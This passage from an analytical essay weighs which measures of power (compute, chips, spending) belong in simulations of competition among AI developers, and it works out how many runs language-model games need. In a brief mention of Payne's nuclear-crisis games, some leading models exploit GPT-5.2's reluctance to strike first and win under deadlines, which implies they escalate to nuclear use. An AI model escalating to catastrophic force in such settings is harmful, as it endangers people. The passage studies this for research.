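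Conflict may depend on a mismatch between two kinds of power. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2023) found that ethnic groups with a large gap between their military and political power were 30 to 50 percent more likely to fight their government. Adding the two kinds of power would hide this gap. A group with 70 points of military power and 10 of political power has the same total as one with 40 points of each, but is more likely to rebel. If a simulation includes conflict between states, its rules should have access to the separate resources as well as the combined score.

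*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, says that most measures of national power are strongly correlated, so choosing one over another is unlikely to make a massive difference. That may be true for a study of thousands of pairs of countries, but it is less reassuring when comparing only two developers. Cloud spending, chips and electric power all put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but the size of its lead ranges from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold depending on the measure.

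The chapter's analysis shows that results can differ even with the same measure throughout. Using the national capability index and data from 1816 to 2014, it found that stronger states were more likely to start conflicts than weaker ones. It also found that unequal pairs of states fought less often, counting conflicts started by either side. Both results can be true, although the chapter treats them as contradictory. Suppose two equal states each have a 2 percent chance of starting a conflict in a given year. In an unequal pair, the stronger state has a 2.5 percent chance and the weaker one 0.5 percent. The stronger state is the more likely aggressor, but the unequal pair's combined chance is 3 percent instead of 4. In both analyses, the balance of power made a negligible difference to the predicted chance of conflict.

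### Does AI competition have enough past outcomes?

No race to AGI has finished, so nobody can repeat Carroll and Kenkel's test on the outcome that matters most in many simulations. Researchers could use smaller contests, such as which of two developers has the better model at the end of a year. They would need about 190 independent contests to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a proxy that predicts the winner correctly 60 percent of the time from a coin toss, at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a proxy that is right 70 percent of the time, they would need about 47.

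Four developers form six pairs, so one contest per pair per year would produce 47 results in about eight years and 190 in about 32. Even these estimates are optimistic because the results aren't independent, since a developer with the best model wins three of the six contests at once. A contest from 2023 may also be of little use for predicting one in 2027, because developers' chips, methods and budgets change so quickly.

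Learning a new measure takes even more data than testing an existing one. Morelli and colleagues used a sample of 369 rebel groups from conflicts between 1992 and 2012. Only 78 had already been matched to an ethnic group, so the researchers used the locations of the fighting to link the rest. A model trained on a few dozen contests between AI developers would mostly fit the peculiarities of those companies.

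Researchers could check for bad proxies by recording each developer's chips, power and spending now, using each measure separately to predict next year's benchmark rankings, and scoring the predictions. A proxy that repeatedly did worse than guessing would be a poor choice for a rule about research progress. The test would be little help in judging whether the same proxy suits a rule about lobbying, because benchmarks don't measure influence.

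Modellers can generate as many simulated outcomes as their budget allows, but these show only what wins inside the game. In Payne's nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 held 57 percent of the two sides' nuclear strength but won none of its open-ended games against other leading models, because it was unwilling to use its weapons first and its opponents exploited this. The pattern reversed in games with deadlines. A modeller who derived a measure of power from the open-ended games would therefore give the larger arsenal no weight, but could find it decisive using the games with deadlines.

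### How many runs a language-model game needs

A language model may make different choices each time it plays the same game, so two runs can end differently even with identical starting values. To tell the effect of a proxy from chance, the modeller has to repeat the game with each proxy. For a result measured in points, the approximate number of runs is:

runs per proxy = 16 × (s ÷ d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the result between identical runs, and d is the difference the modeller wants to detect. The factor of 16 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the 5 percent significance level.

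Suppose Anthropic's overall score has a standard deviation of 6 points across runs with identical settings. With the formula and alignment scores weighted equally, changing its compute from 42 to 68 raises its starting overall score by 4.4 points. If that difference lasts until the end of the game, the modeller needs about 30 runs with each proxy to detect it. Changing compute from 68 to 74 adds 1 point, and detecting that would take about 550 runs with each.

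Ghiberdic and Zoe L ran their simulation dozens of times across four scenarios. If they had run each scenario 12 times and the scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, they could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. None of these changes in compute has an effect that large.

Detecting a change in who wins usually takes more runs, because each game provides only a win or a loss:

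| OpenAI's wins with one proxy | OpenAI's wins with another | Runs needed with each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | About 390 |
| 50% | 70% | About 93 |
| 50% | 80% | About 39 |
| 50% | 90% | About 20 |

Even a result of zero wins could be partly due to chance. If the three models in Payne's 21 games played equally often, each played 14. A model that lost all 14 could still have up to a 19 percent chance of winning each game, at the 95 percent confidence level. Only some of the 14 games were open-ended, so the evidence from those is weaker.

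Reusing the same events and other starting values for both proxies halves the number of runs needed if the paired results have a correlation of 0.5. Running two batches with the same proxy also helps, because any difference between them must come from chance. A difference of similar size between two proxies is therefore not evidence that the proxy matters. Testing many proxies makes false positives more likely. With 12 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will look significant even if no proxy has any effect.

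A modeller with a small budget can begin with the two proxies whose values are furthest apart, here 42 and 74 percent. If enough runs show no important difference in results between these two values, the proxy that gives 68 percent is unlikely to change the result, unless a rule has a threshold between 42 and 74 percent.
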